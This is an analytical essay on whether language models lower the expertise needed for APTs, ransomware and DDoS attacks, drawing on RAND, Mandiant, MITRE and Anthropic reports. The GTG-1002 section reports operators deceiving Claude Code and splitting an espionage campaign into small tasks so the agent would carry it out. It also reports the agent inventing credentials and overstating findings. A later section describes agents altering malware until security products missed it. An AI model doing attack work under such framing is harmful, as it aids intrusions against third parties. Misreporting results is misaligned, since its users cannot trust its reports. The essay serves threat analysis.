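# Expertise in advanced persistent threats, ransomware and DDoS attacks, and whether language models reduce the need for it

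## The three kinds of attack and the kinds of expertise they need

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a group, usually state-backed, that enters a chosen network and stays there undetected for a long time. The term also refers to the intrusion itself. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's data so that an attacker can demand payment. The word is also used for the extortion business around that software. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a service with traffic from many machines until the service fails.

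These attacks have a reputation as work for experts. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain much of what experts have published and write working code, so it is reasonable to ask whether people without training could now do this work. The answer depends a good deal on what "expertise" means, because the word covers several different things that the attacks need in different proportions.

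### What each attack has to achieve

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *advanced persistent threat* (APT) as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who uses several routes (cyber, physical, deception) to establish and extend footholds in an organisation's systems. The adversary may want to steal information continually, undermine the organisation's work, or just be in a position to do so later. It keeps trying over a long period and adapts to the defender's resistance. An APT also has to stay hidden to succeed, though the definition doesn't use that word, because a defender who finds the intruder will lock him out. The American research organisation RAND (2024) estimated, in a study of how to protect AI models from theft, that most APTs persist for years before discovery. That is at the high end compared with the averages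 security firms have published, which are in months, but undiscovered intrusions can't be counted.

A ransomware victim will pay only if it expects refusing to leave it worse off. A company that can restore everything from backups over a weekend has little reason to pay, however strong the encryption is. Many gangs therefore practise double extortion, in which they copy the data before encrypting it and threaten to publish the copy. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models two ransomware scenarios, and both involve double extortion. The victim must also believe that paying will help, so the criminals need decryption that works and some reputation for keeping their word. They need stealth only until the damage is done, because they then have to reveal themselves to demand the ransom.

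A DDoS attack doesn't require entry into the target's network. CISA's *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency published with the FBI, distinguishes a simple denial-of-service attack, in which one computer or a few overwhelm a target, from a distributed one, which uses many machines, often a botnet (a set of hijacked devices under one operator's control). Using many machines produces far more traffic, from so many addresses that blocking them becomes difficult. The attacker may fill the target's connection with traffic, exploit weaknesses in network protocols, exhaust a particular application, or combine these methods. Defenders can respond to all of them by filtering traffic, limiting the rate of requests, adding bandwidth, running copies of the service in several data centres, or using a specialist firm to absorb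 the flood. The attack has to outlast these defences, because taking a website down for a few minutes achieves very little.

### An attack as a chain of steps

Defenders usually describe an intrusion as a chain of steps, which they commonly label using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. MITRE, an American non-profit, began the catalogue in 2013 to document how APTs operated in companies' Windows networks, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The top level of the catalogue lists tactics, which are attackers' aims, and under each tactic are techniques, which are particular ways of achieving that aim.

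The table lists the 14 tactics that Murray and colleagues worked with. The aims follow MITRE's one-line descriptions, and the last column adds a typical sign that the tactic has failed.

| Tactic | The attacker's aim | How failure typically shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | The chosen target is too well defended, or has nothing worth taking |
| Resource Development | Get tools, accounts and servers | The attack never starts |
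| Initial Access | Get into the network | Staff ignore the e-mail, or the software flaw is already closed |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Security software blocks the program |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold | A restart or a new password ends the access |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | The attacker is stuck with an ordinary employee's rights |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Defenders notice and throw the attacker out |
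| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Each further system needs a fresh break-in |
| Discovery | Understand the surroundings | The attacker cannot find the systems that matter |
| Lateral Movement | Go from one machine to others | The damage stays on one machine |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest | The haul is worthless |
| Command and Control | Communicate with the compromised machines | The attacker loses contact with them |
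| Exfiltration | Get the data out | A large transfer raises the alarm |
| Impact | Disrupt or destroy systems and data | Backups survive, or the service recovers |

In April 2026 MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which means looking like normal activity, and Defense Impairment, which means breaking the tools that defenders use to see what is happening. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April and October therefore both list 15 tactics instead of 14. Studies that use 14 tactics cover much the same attacker behavior as studies that use 15.

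As Murray and colleagues point out, real attacks use the tactics in the table in varying order, an attacker may return to the same tactic several times, and few attacks need every one. A DDoS attack uses hardly any of them against the target itself. The operator instead breaks into badly protected devices elsewhere and recruits them into the botnet.

An attack that depends on a chain of steps can succeed no more often than its least reliable step, wherever that step comes in the order. If an attack needs ten steps, and each works nine times in ten provided that the earlier ones worked, the whole attack succeeds 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. If one of those steps instead works only one time in ten, the attack succeeds about 4% of the time, and even perfect help with the other nine steps cannot raise that above 10%. Anyone assessing whether a language model makes an attack easier therefore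 has to ask whether it helps with this bottleneck step.

Murray and colleagues also simplify their models by assuming that a tactic either works or fails and that the attacker needs every tactic in the scenario. They acknowledge that, in practice, an intruder may map half a network and find that half is enough, and that a second lateral movement is often easier than the first because the same method works again.

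### The size of the operation

A chain of steps shows what has to happen in an attack, but not who could do it. RAND devised a scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, to describe this. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints and uses the scale. Each level describes the most that an operation of that class can draw on. The examples in the table are scenarios from Murray and colleagues.

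| Level | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Deceptive e-mails that trick a company into a payment |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Data theft with purchased passwords |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Ransomware against a company |
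| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, and state resources such as legal cover | Sabotage of an energy or water facility |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | Espionage against a government or a defence firm |

Murray and colleagues also place their DDoS scenario at OC3. RAND puts insiders at that level too, such as a disgruntled employee, who has far less skill and money than a criminal syndicate but is already inside the organization.

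The scale grades operations, and the same state may run operations at several levels. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. RAND acknowledges that its five levels combine attackers' funding, expertise, workforce, prior access and infrastructure into one number. This makes the scale awkward for judging what language models change. From OC2 to OC3, the number of people grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold, and a model that made one person as knowledgeable as ten would not also provide a million dollars and a network of servers.

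Even an ambitious attack doesn't need rare skill at every step. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several methods as feasible even for OC1 attackers, including the use of exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and social engineering (deceiving people into giving access). These methods work mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side, so the expertise an attack needs depends partly on the target. But a real campaign typically combines several methods, and amateurs tend to lack the skill to do that.

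### Four things that go by the name of expertise

Some expertise is knowledge that can be written down briefly, such as how a certain kind of software flaw works or what makes an encryption scheme secure or breakable. People who lack it make mistakes that a textbook would have prevented. This is the easiest kind of expertise for a language model to supply, because its training data include many textbooks and it can answer a learner's exact question, at the learner's level, as often as needed.

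Judgement that comes from doing the work many times and seeing what went wrong is harder to write down. An experienced intruder looking at an unfamiliar network has a sense of which odd results matter, whether quiet means that nobody is watching, and when to stop. Someone without that judgement can follow correct instructions until something happens that they don't cover, and then either freezes or carries on and trips an alarm. A language model can plausibly supply part of this judgement. It may offer a good diagnosis if given a good description of the situation, but knowing what to describe is part of the skill. Only experiments can show how much of the gap remains.

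Attackers also need organisation. Ten people working for months need a division of labour and some reason to trust each other. An extortion gang also has to negotiate with its victims, collect the money and avoid the police. Without organisation, a technically perfect attack may still earn nothing. A language model can draft and translate messages and plan a schedule, and it may replace some of the staff, but it cannot vouch for a stranger or provide the legal protection that a state gives its own hackers.

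The last kind, control of infrastructure, is hardly knowledge at all, although people often count it as expertise because getting it takes skill. It means having the servers, stolen accounts and botnet that an attack uses. Without it, a DDoS attacker cannot produce a flood of traffic. A language model might explain how botnets work or write some of the software, but the attacker still needs control of thousands of devices to generate the traffic.

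Very roughly, APTs depend most on judgement, ransomware on organisation and DDoS attacks on infrastructure. If that is right, the kind of expertise that a language model supplies most easily is not the scarcest requirement for any of the three. It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this, though, because meeting one of these requirements can help an attacker meet another. Somebody with enough knowledge and patience can acquire infrastructure, and people develop judgement faster with a good teacher.

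### Building a capability and using one

RAND argues that the cost of an attack, which people often use to judge its difficulty, is a poor measure for groups that have already paid for the capability. For example, a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a group that already has it can use it many times, and each further attack costs much less.

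Something similar is true of cheap tools. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Designing such a cable takes engineering skill that the buyer doesn't need. The buyer still has to get it plugged into the right computer, so using a capability also takes some skill, but a different kind and usually less of it.

Criminal markets depend on this difference. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply the software and support to affiliates, who carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access to others. Booters are websites that sell DDoS attacks to customers with no technical skill. These attacks therefore often need experts to build the tools or gain the access, but not to use them. A language model that could write good ransomware would give a would-be affiliate something he could already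 get in exchange for part of the ransom.

### Help compared with what?

If a man fixes a dripping tap by following a chatbot's advice, it would be odd to credit the chatbot with the whole repair, because without it he would have watched a video or called his brother-in-law. If eight people in ten fix the tap with the chatbot and seven in ten fix it with the video, the chatbot accounts for one extra repair in ten. That difference is the relevant figure, however good the chatbot's explanation was.

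Researchers use "uplift" to mean the improvement in results from using an AI model. Counterfactual uplift is the improvement over the comparator, the best help the person would otherwise have had. For an attacker, the comparator includes web searches, public tools, paid services and accomplices. Murray and colleagues take the baseline for their risk models largely from records of attacks from before criminals widely used AI, so it already reflects whatever attackers could buy or copy at the time.

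A model may perform very well and still add little, because the attacker could have rented a service that does the same job. It may also help a novice (a would-be attacker without security training who depends on other people's tools) a lot even if it provides only information that is already on the web, because he might never have found the right page or might have given up early.

### Advising and acting

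A chatbot in the narrow sense gives advice. The person carries it out, looks at what happened and asks another question. The outcome therefore depends partly on how well the person can follow the advice and observe the results. If he misreads an error message, the chatbot's next answer will be based on a false description.

An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a multi-step task by itself. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, runs each action the model chooses on a computer, returns the result and asks for the next action until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. The person may only name the goal. MITRE's October 2026 release added a campaign that it describes as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. "Assisted" can cover anything from a model that answered a few questions to an agent that entered most of the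 commands.

Agents affect the need for the four kinds of expertise differently from chatbots. A chatbot supplies knowledge and leaves most of the judgement to its user, whereas an agent has to make its own judgements at every step, and may make them badly. Several agents running at once can also begin to serve as a workforce. An agent with an account and a means of payment can rent a server, which loosens the limit on infrastructure, but it would still have to hijack devices to build a botnet.

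## Advanced persistent threats: the skills of staying undetected

The judgement an APT requires is mostly about staying hidden. A spy who wants to read a ministry's e-mail for years has to keep weighing what more he could learn against the risk of being detected. He gets very little feedback, because a defender who has noticed him may watch quietly before acting. He may learn of a mistake only when his access stops working.

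### What the operator has to judge

Attackers begin by choosing a target and a route to it. A skilled operator works out who holds the information, who else can reach it, and which of them monitor their systems least carefully. For example, a supplier to a well-guarded ministry may have weak security. A novice is more likely to attack a famous organization directly, or to take whatever an internet scan turns up. Clumsy reconnaissance seldom ends an attack, because defenders see so much scanning that they mostly ignore it, but an attentive defender may learn from it what the attacker is after.

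The operator then has to get in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers entered by exploiting software flaws in 32% of the 2025 break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, by deceiving someone over the telephone in 11% and by e-mail phishing in 6%. Mandiant estimated that attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before the software's maker released a fix. An operator who holds a flaw unknown to defenders has to decide whether the target is worth using it on, since every use gives them a chance to discover and fix it. A novice, who has no such flaw to protect, may run a published exploit that crashes the server, or send the same deceptive e-mail to the whole company, where one sceptical recipient is enough to alert the security team.

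Once inside, an attacker needs a way back in that will survive a restart, a new password and the departure of the employee whose account he used. Skilled groups prepare several and leave at least one unused, so that a defender who finds the others thinks the job is finished. They also hide where defenders seldom look. Kutscher describes espionage groups that settle in routers and in the appliances staff use to connect from home, which typically lack the monitoring that protects laptops and servers. A back door called BRICKSTORM, which attackers plant on such devices, routinely survives reboots and the usual clean-up. A novice tends to rely on a single well-known remote-control program, which security software recognises. Defenders find him through a new account that nobody requested, or a computer that contacts the same unfamiliar address every ten minutes through the night.

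Moving through the network probably calls for the most judgement. The operator has to learn what is normal there, such as which administrators log in to which machines and at what hour, and act within those patterns. Each move to another machine brings him nearer the data but can leave records on both machines, so sometimes it is best to stay put. Kutscher reports that some intruders use the traffic-recording functions of network devices to read passwords and sensitive data in transit, and never need to touch an office computer. A novice who has stolen a password tries it everywhere. If a receptionist's account attempts to open forty servers in a minute, even a security team with little expertise can see that something is wrong.

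Collection is harder than it looks because the operator must know what his employer wants and recognise it in someone else's filing system, often in a foreign language. A novice either takes worthless files or copies everything. Copying everything takes longer and may give him away, because it involves larger searches than any employee would make.

The operator then has to get the data out of the network, in amounts and at times that fit the organisation's ordinary traffic, which may take weeks. Sending everything in one night to a server the organisation has never contacted alerts the defenders because the transfer is so large. Covering tracks also takes judgement, because a gap in the logs is itself suspicious. Finally, somebody has to decide when the operation is so close to discovery that it should stop or go silent for a few months.

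### The arithmetic of stealth

If each action an intruder takes has an independent chance *p* of setting off an alert that somebody investigates, his chance of staying hidden through *n* actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 200 actions and a 1% chance each time, that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Reducing the chance per action to 0.2% raises it to 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why small differences in care matter so much over a long stay. An intruder who makes a harmful slip once in a hundred actions would probably be detected, even though that error rate would be excellent for a programmer.

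Taking fewer actions can help an intruder stay hidden as much as taking more careful ones. An intruder with a 1% risk of detection per action also has a 67% chance of staying hidden if he needs only 40 actions. But an intruder with a 0.2% risk per action who takes 2,000 actions has only about a 2% chance.

The assumption of independence is wrong. An analyst who has ignored two odd logins may look into the third, so the risk can grow as the operation goes on. Risk also differs between networks. If half of them had nobody watching, so that an action there carried no risk, and each action in the other half carried a 2% risk, the average would still be 1%. But an intruder who picked a network at random would stay hidden about 51% of the time instead of 13%, and one who could tell the two kinds apart in advance would never get caught. Knowing where nobody is looking can therefore help an intruder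 more than working carefully, which helps to explain the interest in routers.

Mistakes in staying undetected are also harder to correct than other mistakes in the attack. If code doesn't run, the attacker can fix it and try again, but he usually cannot undo an action that a defender has noticed.

### How long intruders stay hidden

The median intrusion Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and intruders using BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400, according to Kutscher. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median largely to a subset of intruders who stay for a long time, often in devices that lack standard monitoring. An intruder who spread 200 actions over 122 days would average fewer than two a day.

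Even so, defenders are improving. Organisations found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, compared with 43% in 2024. But many keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover a typical espionage case, they no longer have the record of how the intruder got in. They may then remove the intruder without blocking the original way in.

All these figures describe intrusions that somebody eventually found and that Mandiant investigated, so they don't contradict RAND's estimate of years.

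### SolarWinds and Gamaredon

The SolarWinds intrusion shows the full set of skills. SolarWinds is an American company whose software large organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders had entered its systems by September 2019. The following month they made a harmless change to its software, apparently to test whether anyone would notice. They waited until early 2020 to add a back door, which customers then installed as part of a routine update. The US government later attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

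The group made much of its tooling for this one operation. One program monitored the servers where SolarWinds built its product and replaced a single file during the build, so a developer reading the company's source code would have found nothing odd. The back door lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, checked for security tools, and disguised its traffic as the product's own. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, but the group went further into only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. That restraint makes sense given the arithmetic above, since each extra victim would have been another chance of discovery.

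The security firm FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the intrusion in December 2020 after its staff looked into a second phone registered to an employee's account. The attackers had worked carefully for more than a year before the phone registration, a very ordinary action, drew attention.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in February 2021 that more than a thousand engineers had probably worked on the attack. That would match the headcount of OC5, the top level on RAND's scale. But Microsoft estimated the figure only from traces of the work, and it depends on whether one counts just the people who built the back door or also those who exploited it afterwards. The group that built it was presumably much smaller.

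Gamaredon has spied on Ukraine since about 2013 using well-known methods. Ukraine's security service identifies the group's members as officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, working from Crimea. The group sends deceptive e-mails with malicious attachments, uses fairly simple programs, and makes little effort to hide. When defenders block one version of a tool, the group sends another. By late 2021 the Ukrainian service had counted more than 5,000 attacks by the group.

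This works because Gamaredon doesn't depend on any single foothold. An intruder who has a 13% chance of staying hidden in any one network, and who tries 20 networks independently, has a 94% chance of staying hidden in at least one. The approach suits a spy who will take whatever he can get from a whole government and doesn't mind being detected, but it would be little use against one particular laboratory that must remain unaware of him. "Advanced" may describe an APT's resources and persistence better than its technique, and any assessment of whether AI reduces the skill needed should specify the kind of APT.

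### What the agents did in GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) is a detailed public account of an AI agent in an espionage campaign. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

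The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work. It divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several instances of the model, none of which received the whole attack. The operators lied to the model about who they were and what the work was for.

A person first entered a target. The agents mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit what they found. They then wrote up their findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead. After approval, the agents broke in, gathered passwords and certificates, worked out which systems each one opened, and moved through the network. Meanwhile, a person reviewed the stolen credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems. Finally, the agents searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and wrote a summary, and a person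 chose what to take.

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the campaign. In one example it gives, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, the agents worked on a database for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

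That is a share of the work, not of the skill. A surgeon who spends ten minutes deciding whether to operate supplies more than 3% of the expertise, even if a team then spends six hours on the patient. The operators of GTG-1002 designed the framework and kept the decisions that carried the most risk of exposure. Still, the agents' hours of work would otherwise have required trained people, who are scarce.

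Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking requires knowing roughly what a real result looks like, so a novice would have had more difficulty than the operators did.

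The agents mainly used open-source tools that security testers use every day, and the group's own code connected these tools to the model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work for Anthropic, later compared the campaign with other accounts that the company had banned. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts, but it received the highest possible risk score. They think the way the agents chained the techniques together set it apart.

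Stealth is harder to assess. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, far more than two actions a day. The two rates can't be compared directly as measures of stealth, because not every request touches the victim's network and a six-hour theft may be over before anyone investigates an alert. Anthropic doesn't report how many victims noticed the intrusion themselves, but Anthropic, which supplied the model, did notice the campaign. An attacker who uses a commercial provider's agent may also be noticed by the provider, a risk that an ordinary intruder doesn't face.

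### Doubts about the account

Security researchers quickly objected because Anthropic had published none of the usual indicators of compromise, such as the addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders could use to check their own networks for the same intruder. Outsiders therefore could not confirm the intrusions, the attribution to China or the figure of 80 to 90%. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which had originally given the peak rate as thousands of requests per second.

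Others doubted that the events were as novel as Anthropic claimed. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Automated scanners have indeed sent requests faster than any human for decades. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get a model to follow their instructions so well when other users kept getting refusals and made-up answers. Some critics added that Anthropic had a commercial and political interest in presenting its product as powerful and dangerous.

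The missing evidence is the most serious of these complaints, and it should lower confidence in the exact percentages. The complaint about old tools seems weaker. A scanner lists possible weaknesses and leaves a person to decide what to do next, whereas these agents, if Anthropic's description is right, took the next several steps themselves. As for obedience, most of the requests looked like routine security testing when seen one at a time, and Anthropic does report the made-up answers.

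Kutscher reports that after more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, Mandiant did not consider it the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The vast majority of successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. One campaign with a handful of victims is consistent with those findings.

### State-linked cases since then

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two later espionage operations, this time with some technical indicators. The first, GTG-20006, had at least one Russian-speaking operator. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group behind the SolarWinds intrusion. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular focus on military drones.

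The group used AI at every stage, from registering web addresses for phishing to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Most interestingly, its agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and when one did, they altered and rebuilt the program until the product no longer detected it. Traditionally, when defenders learned to detect an espionage group's tools, skilled people had to build new ones. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, get round detections faster than defenders write them.

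This lowers *p* only for the alerts that a product raises when it recognises a file. It does little to stop an analyst from noticing that an administrator is working at four in the morning. The group dealt with that sort of risk in other ways. For instance, it took over WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice. It also got into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used them to reach travellers with Ukrainian connections, and a human still made each targeting decision.

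The second operation, GTG-10007, comes closer to a real reduction in the expertise needed. Its operators spoke Chinese, and two were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group targeted about 50 organisations. Its AI agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in the software of security products and network appliances, wrote code to exploit the suspected flaws, and tested it on copies in a laboratory. One of these workflows found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. The group got into an education-technology company and a retailer, and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia.

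The ability to find unknown flaws has long separated well-funded attackers from the rest. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of the criminal underground that leaves out state groups, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out that criminals rarely if ever discover new classes of flaw. Academics, security companies and governments discover most of them. If a few students with agents can do part of this work, an important barrier is now lower. But these students were junior professionals, or nearly so. They were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. They had also designed the process that the agents followed. The "possible" flaws still need checking, although the group confirmed several in its own laboratory.

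Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports on hostile uses of AI, draws on what Google sees through its Gemini models and Mandiant's investigations. Early in the year, it described attackers using AI to be more productive in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. By May, Google had seen a suspected Chinese state-linked group use agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The tools kept a running record of the target's exposed systems and used it to choose the next step, with little human oversight. A North Korean group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Suspected Russian groups had padded their malware with harmless code written by a model to make the malicious part harder to spot.

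Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, is the most relevant in the series to stealth. Google found suspected Chinese espionage groups testing open-source agent tools, and one China-linked group building its own, most likely for spying. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes Google as saying that, for now, such tools "trade stealth for velocity". They leave recognisable traces that make them easier to detect, though Google expects later versions to be quieter, as NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* also reports.

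### Which skills the agents replaced

Agents most clearly replace the junior staff of an intrusion team. In these cases they mapped networks, wrote exploits for ordinary weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and read through captured files, with only brief human attention. At least for GTG-20006, they also rebuilt malware after a security product had recognised it, and the operators mostly stepped in when the workflow itself needed refining.

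The search for unknown flaws seems to me a matter of speed so far.

Agents multiplied the number of attempts, while trained people built the laboratory, set the direction and knew what to do with a result. Similarly, professional groups could already do phishing and most malware development, and now do them faster.

The human operators kept the decisions about which targets to choose, which risky moves to approve and what to take. This doesn't prove that a model would decide badly, since an intelligence service might keep those decisions because it has to answer for the consequences. But an agent that reports working credentials when it has none is a poor judge of its own position in a network, and an intruder that misjudges its position will sooner or later do something conspicuous.

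Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the 832 banned accounts they studied had used Claude for defence evasion. This doesn't show that attackers need less skill to stay undetected inside a network, because much of that activity consisted of disguising files and impairing security tools, which an attacker can prepare before entering. Only 6.5% had used the model for lateral movement, where an attacker has to adapt to what they find. That figure shows how many accounts sought help with this step, but it doesn't measure how well a model would have done, since some of the other attackers may have managed the step without help or never reached it.

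Anthropic goes further and claims that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. As an example of AI turning a hacktivist into an advanced persistent threat, it describes a French-speaking operator who got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, a remarkable number for one person. However, he revealed the break-ins by publishing what he stole, so his success is closer to Gamaredon's than to that of the SolarWinds intruders.

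There is hardly any evidence on whether language models reduce the expertise needed for quieter intrusions. Tests on simulated networks without defenders can't provide it, and none of these accounts follows an agent that stayed undetected in one well-defended network for months, deciding each day whether to move or wait. The evidence suggests that the operators in GTG-1002 handed their lasting access to other teams after the first round of collection.

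## Ransomware: writing the software and running the extortion

A ransomware gang has to stay hidden for days or weeks, while a spy may have to for years, but the gang then depends on the victim deciding to pay. The work divides into two jobs. One is writing a program that makes files unreadable in a way that only the criminals can reverse. The other is getting that program into a company, doing enough damage to matter, agreeing a price and collecting the money. Much of the alarm about AI and ransomware concerns the programming, which is the job criminals can more easily do without.

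### Why the key matters more than the cipher

Encrypting files is easy because free code libraries include ciphers that nobody knows how to break. Whether a victim can recover the files without paying depends mostly on how the criminals handle the key, the secret number that reverses the encryption.

Ransomware usually uses two kinds of key. The program makes a new random key on the victim's machine and encrypts the files with it, because this kind of encryption is fast. It then encrypts the random key with a public key, which can't be used to decrypt it. The matching private key never leaves the criminals' computers. A specialist who takes the program apart will find only the public key, so the victim still has to go to the gang.

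A mistake in handling the encryption keys can ruin the business. A victim who can work out the random key, or finds a copy that the program left behind, doesn't need to pay. If the gang uses the same key for everybody, the first victim who pays can pass it to the rest. If the program loses the key, even the criminals can't restore the files, and other victims hear that paying is useless. Computer Weekly's *The Gentlemen emerging as key ransomware player* (2026) mentions such a flaw in ransomware called Vect, which turned it into a wiper, a program that permanently destroys data.

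Rhysida, a gang that appeared in 2023, generated encryption keys that could be guessed. A computer usually produces random numbers by putting a starting value, the seed, through a formula, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the numbers. Rhysida's program derived a 32-bit seed from the time on the victim's clock, which left about 4.3 billion (2³²) possibilities, compared with the cipher's 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. If the seed changes once a second, a victim who knows the day of the attack has only 86,400 seeds to try.

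Researchers at Kookmin University in Seoul and the Korea Internet & Security Agency published the flaw in Rhysida's ransomware in February 2024, and the agency released a free program that recovers the files. Fabian Wosar, who has written many such decryptors, said that he and others had found the flaw months earlier and had been quietly helping victims. Once a flaw is published, the gang can fix it, and Rhysida is still operating.

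Good cryptography textbooks warn against generating keys from the time of day. A developer who doesn't know this could learn it from a language model, or have the model check his code for the mistake.

### From the way in to the money

The other job often begins with a stolen password. Affiliates of The Gentlemen, one of the most active gangs of 2026, used hijacked mailboxes to look for more logins and to send deceptive e-mails from accounts the recipients trusted, according to Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group's Rise*. Attackers can also buy basic access to a company for under $500, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026).

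The attacker then has to find what the victim cannot do without. One locked laptop is worth nothing, so he needs an administrator's rights over most of the network. He also has to reach the backups and recognise which systems stop the business when they fail, which in a factory might include the program that schedules production. A novice tends to encrypt whatever he can access and miss the backup server, so the victim is working again within days.

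Most victims refuse to pay. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that 28% paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Coveware, which negotiates for victims, now puts the figure below one in four. The median payment is $400,000 and the average is just over $1 million. The gang's negotiator has to prove that decryption works and keep up the pressure on victims who may have hired a professional negotiator. He also has to guess what the victim can afford, because the victim may stop answering if he asks for too much, and might have paid more if he asks for too little.

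An extortionist's chance of being paid also depends on how his gang has treated earlier victims, because a victim who hears that paying didn't end the extortion has a reason to refuse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026), the South African technology company MIP Holdings paid The Gentlemen to delete its stolen data. The gang later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site, the website where it threatens to publish data, to get ransoms from them too.

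Finally, the gang has to launder the payment. Bitcoin transactions stay on a public ledger, so investigators can follow the money from one address to the next for years. The gang needs to break that trail and then find someone who will exchange the coins for ordinary money without asking who is selling them. These people charge a fee, and some cheat their clients or talk to the police. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, paid 75 bitcoin to affiliates of a gang called DarkSide. Within about a month the FBI had traced the payment and seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin.

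### Conti's payroll

Conti was one of the largest ransomware gangs when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It declared support for the Russian government the next day, and two days later someone sympathetic to Ukraine began publishing its internal chats, starting with about 60,000 messages. The chats suggest that Conti operated like a badly run software company.

Brian Krebs, a journalist who went through the chats, found that Conti had between 65 and roughly 100 people on salary at a time. Programmers wrote the malware and testers checked it against security products. Administrators maintained the servers, reverse engineers took apart other companies' software to look for weaknesses, and hackers broke into networks and released the ransomware. Recruiters searched ordinary Russian job sites for staff. Many staff earned about $1,000 to $2,000 a month for a five-day week, while negotiators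 got a commission of 0.5% to 1% of the ransom. Some recruits apparently believed they were working on legitimate security-testing tools.

Conti's managers fined people for poor work and named an employee of the month. They also had trouble keeping staff and paying bills. Shortly before the leak, one manager told everybody that the boss had gone quiet, that there was no money for wages, and to take two or three months off. Even so, Chainalysis estimated that Conti had extorted at least $180 million in 2021.

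Very few of these people could have carried out an attack alone. Conti could get by with mediocre programmers because somebody hired them, told them what to do and usually paid them. A model that writes good code supplies little of this organisational expertise.

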